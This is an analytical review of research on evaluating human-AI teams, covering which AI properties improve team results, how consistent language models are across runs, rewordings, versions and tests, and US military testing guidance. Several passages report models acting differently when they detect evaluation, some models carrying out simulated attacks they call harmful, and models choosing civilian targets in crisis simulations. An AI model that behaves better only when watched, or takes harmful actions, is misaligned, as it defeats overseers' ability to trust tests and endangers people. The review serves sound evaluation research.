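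Biswas and colleagues tested an adaptive AI partner with 25 people in a version of *Overcooked* with three recipes. Each dish required ingredients from both players, who couldn't discuss which recipe to make. The researchers report that people completed more dishes with this AI than with AIs trained by other methods, and found it more responsive. This is direct evidence on team results, but it comes from a small study of one game. The study also compares whole training methods, so it can't isolate the effect of adaptiveness.

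A person's beliefs about the partner can also affect team performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team* (2025), teams with a supposed AI teammate did worse than all-human teams, although a human expert secretly controlled that teammate. The gap grew as the task became harder. Researchers who compare an AI with a human partner could therefore mistake the effect of the label for a fault in the model. Comparing two AIs under the same label reduces this risk.

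### Which properties have the best evidence?

The ranking below gives most weight to experiments in which real people worked with AIs that differed in the property being ranked and researchers measured the team's result.

| Rank | Property | Evidence from teams | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | People with GPT-4o beat people with Llama by 9 points in *ChatBench* | The models also differed in other ways |
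| 2 | Learnable errors | Simple error boundaries and compatible updates raised scores in the Marvin game | Teaching people a language model's errors hasn't clearly raised team accuracy |
| 3 | Adaptiveness | AIs trained to work with varied or adaptive partners scored higher with people in *Overcooked* | The evidence comes from one game, and the AIs differed in more than adaptiveness |
| 4 | Calibration | Showing confidence figures made no significant difference in pooled experiments | Those experiments didn't compare good calibration with bad |
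| 5 | Predictable actions | Hanabi players preferred a rule-based partner but scored no better with it | The AIs differed in more than predictability |

Accuracy ranks first because evidence from both language models and games supports it, though a team with a more accurate AI must also perform better to achieve synergy. The order of the last three properties is much less certain. The theoretical case for calibration is stronger than the case for adaptiveness when an AI gives advice, but adaptiveness matters more when it works alongside people in a kitchen or cockpit. Predictability may also deserve a higher rank than its results in Hanabi suggest, because errors that people can learn to anticipate are a form of predictability.

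The evidence supports buyers narrowing the choice by accuracy, then deciding between close competitors by how easily users can learn when each model errs. When two models have similar accuracy, Bansal and colleagues recommend the one whose errors are less random. If that model is slightly less accurate, they advise estimating whether people's better judgement of when to trust it would make up the difference. A short trial with the intended users could provide that estimate.

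## How stable is the behaviour of current language models?

People can learn where an AI fails only if it keeps failing in the same places, and current language models are only partly consistent in this way. Their average scores usually change little when an evaluator repeats a test. But their answers to individual questions can change from one run to the next, or with the wording, the earlier conversation, a new version or a sign that someone is testing them. To measure stability, an evaluator changes one of these things, keeps the rest the same and compares the results.

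| Kind of stability | What the evaluator changes | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Across repeated runs | Nothing | How often the runs agree |
| Across rewordings | The words, but not the meaning | Accuracy or agreement across the wordings |
| Within a session | What came earlier in the conversation | Whether the same question still gets the same answer |
| Across versions | The model | The share of the old version's right answers that the new one keeps |
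| Between test and use | Signs that this is a test | The difference in behaviour with and without the signs |

### Repeated runs

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, choosing each from a list of possibilities with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable piece. Even then, two runs can differ, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that providers don't guarantee identical output, partly because they process requests in batches.

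Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how much this matters for agents that carry out tasks. The evaluator runs each of T tasks several times and records p, the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is then

C = (1/T) × the sum over tasks of (2p − 1)².

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

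Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80% chance of solving each task, so with five runs per task its consistency averages about 0.49. Both would get the same benchmark score, but a person could learn to take over the 20 tasks the first agent fails and would have no way of knowing which tasks to take over from the second. With so few runs, the measure also overstates the consistency of unstable agents. An agent that succeeded half the time at random would average 0.2 instead of 0.

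Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. All the models had low outcome consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

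The researchers also combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates into an overall reliability score. Over the two years, this score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The 26 airline tasks are a small sample, and the researchers tested only one set-up of tools and instructions per benchmark, so other set-ups could give different results.

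Newer models can be less repeatable than older ones. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI models each graded the same homework from 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same score every time, but GPT-5 did so for only three. A student's score varied by up to 1 point with GPT-4.1 and up to 5 points with GPT-5. This is probably because GPT-4.1 can run at temperature zero, while the versions of GPT-5 tested couldn't go below 1.

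*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) used language models to find personal details in medical notes. Over five trials, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.018, compared with 0.002 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus did not accept a temperature setting through the Amazon service the researchers used, but this may explain only some of the difference, because Opus was also part of a more complicated procedure.

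Average scores can hide changes in a model's individual outputs between runs, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. When GPT-5 predicted spreadsheet users' next actions in *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026), one of its average scores stayed between 22.3 and 24.0 over five runs. The average may be all a buyer needs to compare models, but a student whose work is graded by a model wants to know whether a second run would have given a different grade.

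Even average scores can vary from one round of testing to the next. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports three rounds of medical questions for several models, including Claude Opus 5. Three of its scores for Opus 5 stayed between 97.7 and 99.1, but another was 37.1, 43.4 and 43.2 in successive rounds. For at least six models, this score was lowest in the first round. That points more to a shared cause, such as a difference in how the researchers' software scored the answers, than to chance variation in each model. Evaluators may therefore need to repeat the scoring as well as the test. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that an evaluation's conclusion can change just because the researchers drew a different sample of answers.

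### Do agents repeat the same steps?

An agent can reach the same result in different ways, which matters to anyone who has to follow or check its work. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did every task ten times at a temperature of 1, a common default, for a total of 1,140 records.

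To compare two runs, Yagubyan lists the tools that the agent used in each and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer list.

If one run searches the email, looks up the sender and creates a meeting, and another skips the lookup, their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The average over all pairs of runs was 0.87. Agreement on the agents' inputs to the tools, such as dates and search terms, was lower, at 0.69. The final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even when the runs used the same tools in the same order.

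The agents were less stable on ambiguous tasks, where agreement on the inputs was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on clear ones. Ambiguity had a larger effect than the choice of model. People can therefore make an agent more stable by giving it clearer instructions.

Agents that used similar tools on every run were right more often. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task by how similar their tool use was across runs. The more similar group was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the less similar group. Differences in the inputs didn't predict mistakes. Yagubyan therefore suggests using tool similarity to judge reliability without an answer key. But the scoring counted a run as wrong if it left out a required tool, which explains part of the relationship.

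Yagubyan also found that 60% of differences began in the first two steps and recommends monitoring those steps. Even the hard tasks took only about three steps on average, which makes this finding less striking. The models tested are also old, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are among the newest. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, which chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied their order.

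### Rewordings

Users seldom phrase a request exactly as an evaluator did. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, measure stability by giving an agent one original request and n rewordings, then averaging the similarity k of every pair of outputs:

U = [2 / (n(n + 1))] × the sum over pairs of k(yᵢ, yⱼ).

The similarity can be 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones, or it can measure how close the meanings are. The original prompt and four rewordings give five outputs, which form ten pairs. If four outputs agree and one differs, six of the ten pairs match, so U is 0.6.

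Raj and colleagues also provide a statistical test of whether an agent is perfectly consistent. A single mismatch disproves perfect consistency, so the size of U is more useful than the test's result.

Rabanser and colleagues use a simpler measure: accuracy on reworded requests divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A language model reworded each request five times in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost much more on the general ones. The researchers suggest that an airline booking system leaves few ways to act on a misunderstanding, whereas on the open web an agent that misreads a question can search for the wrong thing.

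This ratio can miss unstable behaviour. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with either wording, the ratio is 1, even if rewording made it fail 15 tasks it had solved before and solve 15 others. Comparing the results task by task would reveal the change.

The two groups disagree about what disrupts agents most. Rabanser and colleagues found that models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats but varied widely in how they handled rewording. Raj and colleagues report that agents that coped with rewording often failed when the structure of the task changed. Raj and colleagues made larger changes, such as moving the description of a software fault into a separate issue-tracking system, which may explain the difference. Rabanser and colleagues say they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in real use.

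### Earlier parts of a conversation

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested how earlier questions affect later answers. They gave language models two personality questionnaires with 71 statements in total, such as "Is a reliable worker". The models rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement described them. In the main experiment, the researchers set the temperature to zero, kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, and asked the questions in 250 random orders.

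Reordering alone shifted the scores. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had standard deviations above 0.3 points. A standard deviation of about 0.3 can mean that a model rates a statement 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth, which few users would notice. It can also mean that a model answers 4 in 99 orders out of 100 and 1 in the other, and that rare jump could matter much more. The figure for very large models also rests on few examples, since only one model in the main experiment, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, was known to be that large.

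To isolate the effect of the conversation, Tosato and colleagues also compared answers with and without the earlier questions. The conversation made the four models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less consistent. However, 100 rewordings of each statement made the four largest models vary more than reordering did.

Models that reasoned step by step before answering, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, also varied more. But Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable on tasks, so the greater variation may not apply beyond questionnaires.

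A questionnaire with one-digit answers is also a poor substitute for a long working session, in which an AI may read documents, use tools and lose track of early instructions. A better test would be to give the AI the same task at the start and end of a day's work, and again in several fresh sessions. The fresh sessions are needed to distinguish the effect of the long conversation from ordinary variation between runs.

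### Do questionnaire scores predict behaviour?

An AI's description of its own personality is a poor guide to what it will do on a task. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in tests of risk-taking (measured with a card game), social bias, honesty and sycophancy. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

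Only about 24% of the relationships between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only the largest Qwen model, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

When Han and colleagues told models to adopt an agreeable personality, the models described themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy hardly changed (p = 0.67). In a separate comparison, training models to follow instructions made their questionnaire answers about 40% less variable. Stable self-descriptions therefore aren't evidence that a model will act accordingly.

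This result depends partly on using people as the standard. Han and colleagues would count it as a mismatch if a trait reliably predicted a model's behaviour but in the opposite direction from the human pattern. Tosato and colleagues cite other research in which models' self-reports did correlate with their behaviour, though they accept that the validity of such reports is disputed.

Newer models show a similar gap between what they say and what they do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026) examines an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute involving an Anthropic model. In simulations, most of the models tested went ahead with an attack that, when asked directly, they described as harmful to real people. Evaluators therefore have to watch an AI do a task to find out how it will behave.

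### New versions

Users can often choose their own wording and start a new conversation, but developers decide when to replace a model. The research organisation Epoch AI put the median time a model spends at the top of its capability index at about seven weeks in 2026. A model that loses first place may stay available for much longer, but developers also update their own products quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and within a year researchers had tested Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5.

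Customers can often keep using the same release of a model by requesting its dated name, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. This avoids an automatic move to the successor, but providers don't promise identical answers even at temperature zero. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, warns that companies can also change the models behind their online services without notice. He therefore stored the time, model name and provider with every answer, so that other researchers can tell what he tested.

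Variation between runs also lowers Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score, which is the share of tasks the old version got right that the updated version also gets right. The agent with an 80% chance of solving each task would score about 0.8 when compared with itself, because it would fail a fifth of the tasks it had just solved. An evaluator should therefore run the old version twice and attribute to the update only the losses that exceed those between the two runs.

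### Tests and real use

An AI that behaves differently when it detects a test can mislead even a careful evaluator. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, each set to low or high, to produce 32 scenarios. Each model judged every scenario ten times with the plain prompt and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

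Across the 12,800 judgements, the sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, a drop of 13.4 points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2). Willingness fell for all 20 models, by between 5.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 26.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average fell almost to zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, each fact moved the answers when it went from low to high. Chupilkin calculated the standard deviations separately for each model and condition so that the lower scores in the test condition wouldn't distort the comparison.

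| Fact | Effect on willingness | Size without the sentence | Size with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Raises it | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | Raises it | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | Lowers it | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | Lowers it | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | Lowers it | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The probability of success was the most important fact for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but with it, civilian victims were the most important for 12. This happened mainly because the probability of success mattered less, and the small increase in the effect of civilian victims could easily be chance. An evaluator who looked only at the average would see more peaceful models and miss the change in how they weighed the facts.

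The experiment shows that models react to being told about a test, but it doesn't measure how they behave in real use, and even the plain prompt is obviously an artificial exercise. The extra sentence may have worked as an instruction to consider human values, and Chupilkin acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of "tested" from that of "alignment" or "human values". Adding a sentence about a test of military skill would help separate them. He also stresses that the result doesn't show that any model was deceiving anyone.

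The investigation of Mythos 5 comes closer to real use, because the models could act in a simulated environment. It found that more recent Anthropic models more often showed awareness that their alignment might be under evaluation, and that this generally led them not to attack. Claude Opus 5.5 may therefore have done better partly because it recognised the test. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of one comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its results. If this trend continues, it will become harder to learn from simulations how the strongest models behave elsewhere.

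### Stable answers can be wrong

A stable AI can still be wrong. An agent that fails every task on every run gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a less extreme case, in which language models picked the most important genes from a table of statistical results. The researchers ran each set-up ten times and compared the models' lists with one another and with a list from a standard statistical method.

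One study measured agreement between two lists of genes as the number on both divided by the number on either. If a model picks the same 20 genes every time, its stability is 1. But if only five of them are among the 20 on the reference list, its agreement with that list is 5/35, or 0.14. The models in the study were almost perfectly stable from run to run, but their selections could still differ systematically from those of the statistical method. Some selected too many genes or named genes that weren't in the table. Small changes in the wording of the prompt could also sharply change which genes they selected.

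The players who learned Marvin's mistakes showed that a stable error can still be easier to work with than a random one. But people have to discover the error first, and seeing the same wrong answer repeatedly may instead convince them that it is right.

### Do stability scores match what users notice?

Developers usually calculate stability with software, which may not count the same differences as a person would. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had three small language models answer 100 prompts ten times each. They then asked 2,976 people to each rate five pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, on a six-point scale. They averaged the ratings for each pair after dropping the highest and lowest. As in Raj and colleagues' formula, a prompt's consistency was the average similarity of its answers, but here people rated the similarity instead of software.

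Overall, four common automatic measures of text similarity had correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 with people's ratings. The correlations were 0.51 to 0.70 for prompts from real chatbot users, compared with up to 0.91 for questions about a short story. A developer who checked a measure only on the story questions could therefore overestimate how well it reflects what users see.

In *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)*, Akgul concludes from this study, which he co-authored, that a model can look stable on a technical measure but be unpredictable to a user, or look unstable but be predictable. The office agents in Yagubyan's experiment are an example of the second case, since they would have counted as unstable on a measure that required identical messages, even when they had used the same tools in the same order. Akgul recommends checking automatic measures against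 human judgements from time to time, especially after a major update. He adds that variety can be useful, for example when someone wants several different ideas.

The participants in Wu and colleagues' study compared answers side by side, which users rarely do. Someone who asks a chatbot a question once may never find out that it would have answered differently a minute later, but two colleagues who ask the same question and get conflicting advice will notice at once. To measure the instability that users experience, researchers would have to follow people through real work and ask them to predict what the AI will do next.

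## Must the AI be characterised and stable before a team is evaluated?

An evaluator can measure how well a team performs without first knowing how its AI behaves or whether that behaviour will last. But without that knowledge, nobody can tell why the team got its score or whether another team would get the same one. The same team might also score differently after an update to the AI.

The case for requiring a stable, characterised AI seems to have no single author. Its parts come from military testers, from human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, and from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Together they make an argument in three steps:

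1. A team result belongs to a particular pairing of people and AI on a particular task.
2. To explain the result, repeat it or apply it to another team, an evaluator has to know what the AI did.
3. An evaluator can't know this if the AI's behaviour varies in unknown ways.

If a team's AI is uncharacterised or unstable, one could conclude that evaluating the team is meaningless or, more weakly, that the result is real but the evaluator can't attribute it to particular features of the AI or carry it over to other teams.

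### The evidence for each step

There is good evidence that team results depend on the particular pairing of people and model. People in *ChatBench* did better with GPT-4o than with Llama, and models can differ even more in other settings. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose military actions in 90 simulated crises. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. No people took part, so these aren't team results, but a commander using Llama would have had almost four times as many such proposals to reject as one using Gemini.

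The human-AI pairing also includes how people use the AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work with language models. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when the model commented on their writing, while experts did worse when the model did most of the writing.

To explain a result, an evaluator has to rule out other causes. *Out of sync* (2026) studied learners who worked in groups with an AI teammate for five weeks. It argues that researchers can learn how such a teammate shapes a group only by keeping the AI constant and varying one social feature at a time, which a human actor couldn't do. The study used TRAIL, a platform that lets researchers set up the same AI teammate repeatedly. Participants' language, their ratings of the AI and their views of the team's collaboration changed on different timescales. If the AI had also changed from week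 to week, the researchers would have struggled to tell whether the people or the AI had caused these shifts.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input and rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Wang and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether AI systems are too unstable for anyone to develop a reliable test for them.

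An AI may also lack the property that a team experiment is meant to study. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova (2026) told six language models that they had a high or low level of one of five personality traits, then gave them a personality questionnaire. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of model, trait and level. When told to be disagreeable, GPT-4o Mini averaged 1.21 for agreeableness on a scale from 1 (least agreeable) to 5 (most agreeable), but Claude 3 Haiku averaged 3.39, above the midpoint of 3.

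Suppose a researcher gives teams a "disagreeable" Claude 3 Haiku and finds no effect on their scores. The researcher would have to check the AI's behaviour to tell whether disagreeableness makes no difference or the AI was never disagreeable. Giving the AI a questionnaire wouldn't be enough, since Han and colleagues found that models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to what they do. The models Kao and Volkova tested are old, and the problem was much smaller when they asked for high levels of a trait.

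Only unknown variation causes this problem, so the argument doesn't require an AI to behave identically every time. If a model randomly fails one task in five, an evaluator who has measured the failure rate can plan for it. A model that always fails on the same tasks is more consistent, but it may still surprise an evaluator who doesn't know which ones.

### Would the result be meaningless?

A team can be evaluated before its AI is characterised or stable. Suppose a hospital randomly gives half its doctors access to an AI for a month, and their diagnoses are significantly more accurate than their colleagues'. The hospital has good evidence that access to the AI helped those doctors that month, even if nobody knows where the AI fails or how often its developer changed it.

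The strong conclusion would also rule out most evaluations of human teams, because people vary from day to day and few employers have measured exactly where each employee makes mistakes. AI systems may be a special case, but only in a way that supports the weak conclusion, which is about carrying results over. Bowers and colleagues point out that people share a baseline similarity in how they think and behave, which a person and an AI lack. This similarity makes it easier to guess how a result with one colleague will apply to another.

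A team result is least useful when the AI behaves differently because someone is testing it. Recent models react to signs that they are being tested. If a model becomes more cautious when it detects a test, the score is for a team with a more cautious AI than it will have at work, and adding participants won't fix this.

The case for characterising the AI first is stronger when a team trial could hurt someone. Drinkall argues that nobody can design safe ways for people and language models to work together in the military without a rigorous understanding of the models' biases and failures. In the simulations, all three models chose some civilian targets, and a score for harm to civilians rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. An army should discover such behaviour before it uses the model in a live exercise, and a short test could miss the increase. This argument is about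 safety, so it hardly applies to low-risk tasks such as labelling photographs of birds.

The weak conclusion holds. The hospital doesn't know whether its doctors improved because the AI gave good answers or because consulting it made them think for longer. It also can't be confident that the next version will help its doctors, or that this one would help doctors elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to keep the same AI for another month needs to know much less than a regulator deciding whether every hospital may use it for years.

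### What instability costs

Random variation makes a study more expensive, while differences between versions limit what the study can show. The difference is easy to see in numbers. (All the figures in this example are illustrative arithmetic, not published results.)

Suppose an evaluator wants to find out which of two AI systems makes the better partner, and gives each system to a separate group of people. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points when individual scores have a standard deviation of s, each group needs roughly

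n = 16 × s² / d²

people. With a standard deviation of 20 and a difference of 5 points, this is 16 × 400 / 25 = 256.

Suppose each AI also varies from run to run, adding independent variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. Variances add, so the total variance is 400 + 100 = 500, and each group needs 320 people. The evaluator can deal with the instability by recruiting 25% more participants. If one group worked without AI, only the other would have the extra variation, and 288 people in each group would be enough.

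However, the variation has to be independent across participants. If the experimenter generates one set of AI answers for a classroom of 20 people, they all share the same good or bad run, so their scores rise and fall together. Each group being compared then needs 16 × (400 + 20 × 100) / 25 = 1,536 people. Giving every participant a fresh run avoids this.

Differences between versions are a harder problem. Suppose the evaluator compares a team with people working alone, and the team's true gain varies between versions of the AI with a standard deviation of v = 4 points. Let e be the standard error from having a limited number of participants, and k the number of versions tested. If the evaluator uses the average gain to predict the gain with the next version, the typical error is

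√(e² + v² + v²/k).

The table leaves out run-to-run variation and assumes that the evaluator divides the team participants equally between the versions.

| People per group | Versions tested | Typical error for the versions tested | Typical error for the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 1.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 256 | 4 | 1.8 points | 4.8 points |
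| 256 | 16 | 1.8 points | 4.5 points |

Recruiting 10,000 people per group measures one version's gain very precisely but hardly improves the prediction for the next version. If the measured gain is 5 points, the next version's gain could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to 16. Testing more versions helps somewhat, but the prediction's typical error cannot fall below 4 points, because the next version will have its own strengths and weaknesses.

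In practice, the evaluator would also have to estimate how much versions differ, which a study of a single version can't show. The formula assumes that versions vary around a constant average. If each version is better than the last, past results will tend to underestimate the next one.

An unrecorded change during a study is worse still. If one version raises scores by 8 points and its replacement halfway through raises them by 2, the study will report a gain of about 5, which is wrong for both versions. An evaluator who has recorded the change can analyse the halves separately. Hong and colleagues recorded when new models became available during their laboratory trial, but the trial's main result still covers a changing set of models.

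### Objections and replies

**An AI's behaviour alone doesn't predict its effect on a team.** *ChatBench* showed that benchmark scores alone don't predict it. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, teams did worse when people believed that an expert human partner was an AI, which a test of the partner's skill could not have predicted.

This is a strong objection to replacing team tests with tests of the AI. But the argument is that the AI must be characterised so that evaluators can identify and explain what happened in the team test.

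The objection does affect what evaluators should measure. A description of how the AI responds to vague questions, or to a user's mistakes late in a long session, will explain more about a team than another benchmark score. If someone has kept records of the team's sessions, evaluators can write some of this description after the team test, so the AI doesn't always have to be characterised beforehand.

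**People want a partner that adapts.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that good collaborators adjust to their partner's knowledge, goals and state of mind. They would test how well an AI adapts to different users instead of treating differences in its behaviour as noise. An AI that gave everyone the same answer might be unpleasant to work with, even if it were easy to evaluate.

An AI that adapts can still be stable if it adapts in a consistent way, such as by reliably giving novices longer explanations than experts. To measure the effect of adaptation, an evaluator can start every team with the same copy of the AI and let only some of the copies adapt. Suppose teams with an adaptive AI gain 10 points over five sessions, while teams with a frozen copy gain 3. Practice probably accounts for about 3 points of the first group's improvement and adaptation for the other 7.

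**Developers replace models before studies end.** A human trial can take a year to design, run and publish, and by then few people may still use the model. Any slow study has this problem, but requiring characterisation first makes it worse. If characterisation takes three months and the team trial takes six, running them one after the other gives a result in nine months, while running them at the same time gives one in six.

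Some findings can still hold after a model is replaced, though. The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues covered different generations of AI, yet both found augmentation without synergy on average. An average over hundreds of experiments may change more slowly than individual products do. Findings about how to organise a team may also last longer than scores for a particular model, but researchers have to repeat the experiments with newer models to find out.

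**AI systems used at work change too, so results from a study with a frozen model may mislead.** A frozen model gives people more time to learn its errors than they would get at work. The study would also miss the harm from incompatible updates, such as the one in the Marvin game.

This objection is right about studies that try to predict results at work. In those studies, the evaluator should change the AI deliberately rather than let it change unnoticed. For example, some randomly chosen teams could receive an update halfway through while the others keep the old version. Comparing the two groups would show how much the new version helps and how much the change itself disrupts the team. A frozen model is still better for finding out why one way of working beats another.

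### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What an evaluator learns | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and log the version | Which AI produced the result | The result may not apply to other versions |
| Repeat runs | How much the AI varies by chance | Repeated runs reveal nothing about future updates |
| Sample several versions | How much the result depends on the version | Future versions may differ from past ones |
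| Retest after updates | Whether the result still holds | The cost recurs with every update |
| Test in stages | Which faults to fix before recruiting people | An AI that does well alone may still be a poor partner |

Every team study should log the date, the model's full name, its settings, the instructions and tools it had, and the conversations, since logging takes almost no effort. If the provider later withdraws the model, the saved conversations may be the only remaining evidence of how it behaved. Keeping the model version fixed is harder with an online service. A model the evaluator runs on their own computers won't change unexpectedly, but it may not be the model people want to use.

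Running the AI alone repeatedly is also inexpensive. Wang and colleagues explain how to analyse the results with multilevel models, which separate the variation due to prompt wording, the AI's assigned role, and the AI model itself. They suggest treating an AI as a single "person" if its answers vary little between settings, and as a whole population if they vary a lot. An evaluator who finds large variation would then need to test a sample of settings, just as a study of people needs more than one person. Nobody has established how much variation is too much, though Wang and colleagues suggest comparing it with the variation within and between people.

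Sampling several versions is most useful when a buyer can't control updates. In the earlier example, the evaluator could test each of four versions with 64 people instead of one version with 256. This lowers the typical error for the next version from 5.9 to 4.8 points but raises the error for any particular version from 1.8 to 2.8. A regulator concerned with a whole product line may accept this trade-off, while a company that has already chosen a version probably wouldn't.

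Retesting is the only one of these methods that directly measures how a new version affects the team. Repeating the full study after every update would be too expensive for most organisations, but a smaller study can still catch serious harm. By the formula above, about 64 people per group are enough to detect a 10-point drop. To decide when such a study is worthwhile, an evaluator can first give the old and new versions the same saved requests from real users. If the new version fails on cases where people had learned to trust the AI, the evaluator has good reason to recruit people again. If nothing seems to have changed, the risk is lower, but a new style of explanation could still change how much people rely on the same answers.

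Staged testing, such as Kulveit and colleagues' three tiers, saves money and protects participants by putting the cheap checks first. But an AI that does badly in an early test can still help a team. The programmers in *CentaurEval* gained from AI systems that could solve almost none of the tasks alone. Early tests should therefore screen for dangerous or unusable behaviour, and the team test should measure how much the AI helps.

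For most organisations, it seems best to fix and record the AI's version, run it alone several times, test the team, and then run small retests after updates. Sampling many versions makes more sense for researchers who want to draw conclusions about language models in general.

### How the US military tests AI partners

Military testers have written detailed rules for testing AI with its users, but the rules only partly cover language models. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, which check whether a system works for its intended users under realistic conditions. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and excludes generative AI until testing procedures for it mature. Two days later, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced a toolkit for managing the risks of generative AI (*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes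 Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). The department's February 2025 guidebook also left generative AI testing to later releases.

Under the manual, operational testers *may* test the AI model as a standalone component, but they *must* evaluate how it works with the rest of the system and with the human-machine team. They must also check whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it goes beyond its expected limits, and whether they can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. The test strategy must include a model card describing the AI's abilities and limitations. The department therefore requires some characterisation of the AI, but operational testers don't have to run a complete standalone test before testing the team.

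CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) divides the work into four areas:

- **AI model:** the model and its data, measured against the needs of the mission.
- **Systems integration:** whether the model works reliably and securely inside a larger system.
- **Human systems integration:** whether the system helps people understand their situation, make informed decisions and carry out their missions.
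- **Operational testing:** whether the system can perform representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries.

With a language model, the first two areas can be hard to separate. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025), which does research for the department, examined test harnesses, software that runs tests automatically. It found that building one for an ordinary classifier was fairly straightforward, but that systems containing generative AI needed more research. Its proposed framework didn't distinguish a language model from the system built around it, and it recommended that future work test the model separately. The distinction matters when working out why a team failed, because the system's search software may have given a good model the wrong document.

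O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, offers a more practical plan. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, uses the example of a system that searches a collection of documents and answers questions from what it finds. Testers begin with a diagram of the system's parts, since each part and connection could affect the results. They then list the factors that might matter, in five groups:

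| Group | Examples of what testers vary or record |
|---|---|
| Users | Experience, knowledge of the subject, workload, typing errors |
| Tasks | Difficulty, number of steps, time available |
| Documents | File type, tables, outdated or contradictory information |
| System | Version and configuration |
| Answers | Correctness, consistency, number of sources needed |

Testing every combination of factors would be impossible, so testers have to choose those most relevant to the mission. They keep the system fixed during each test, then repeat the test after updates. O'Brien also recommends recording users' success rates and completion times with and without the language model. A test for synergy would also need to measure the AI working alone.

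Some of the questions should probe known weaknesses. O'Brien suggests questions where the right answer is "no", where the user has made a false assumption, or where the documents don't contain the answer. To test consistency, testers can repeat a question many times or challenge the system with "Are you sure?" Different answers aren't necessarily a problem, since a system can summarise a regulation well in several ways, but users can't depend on it if its summaries switch between acceptable and unacceptable.

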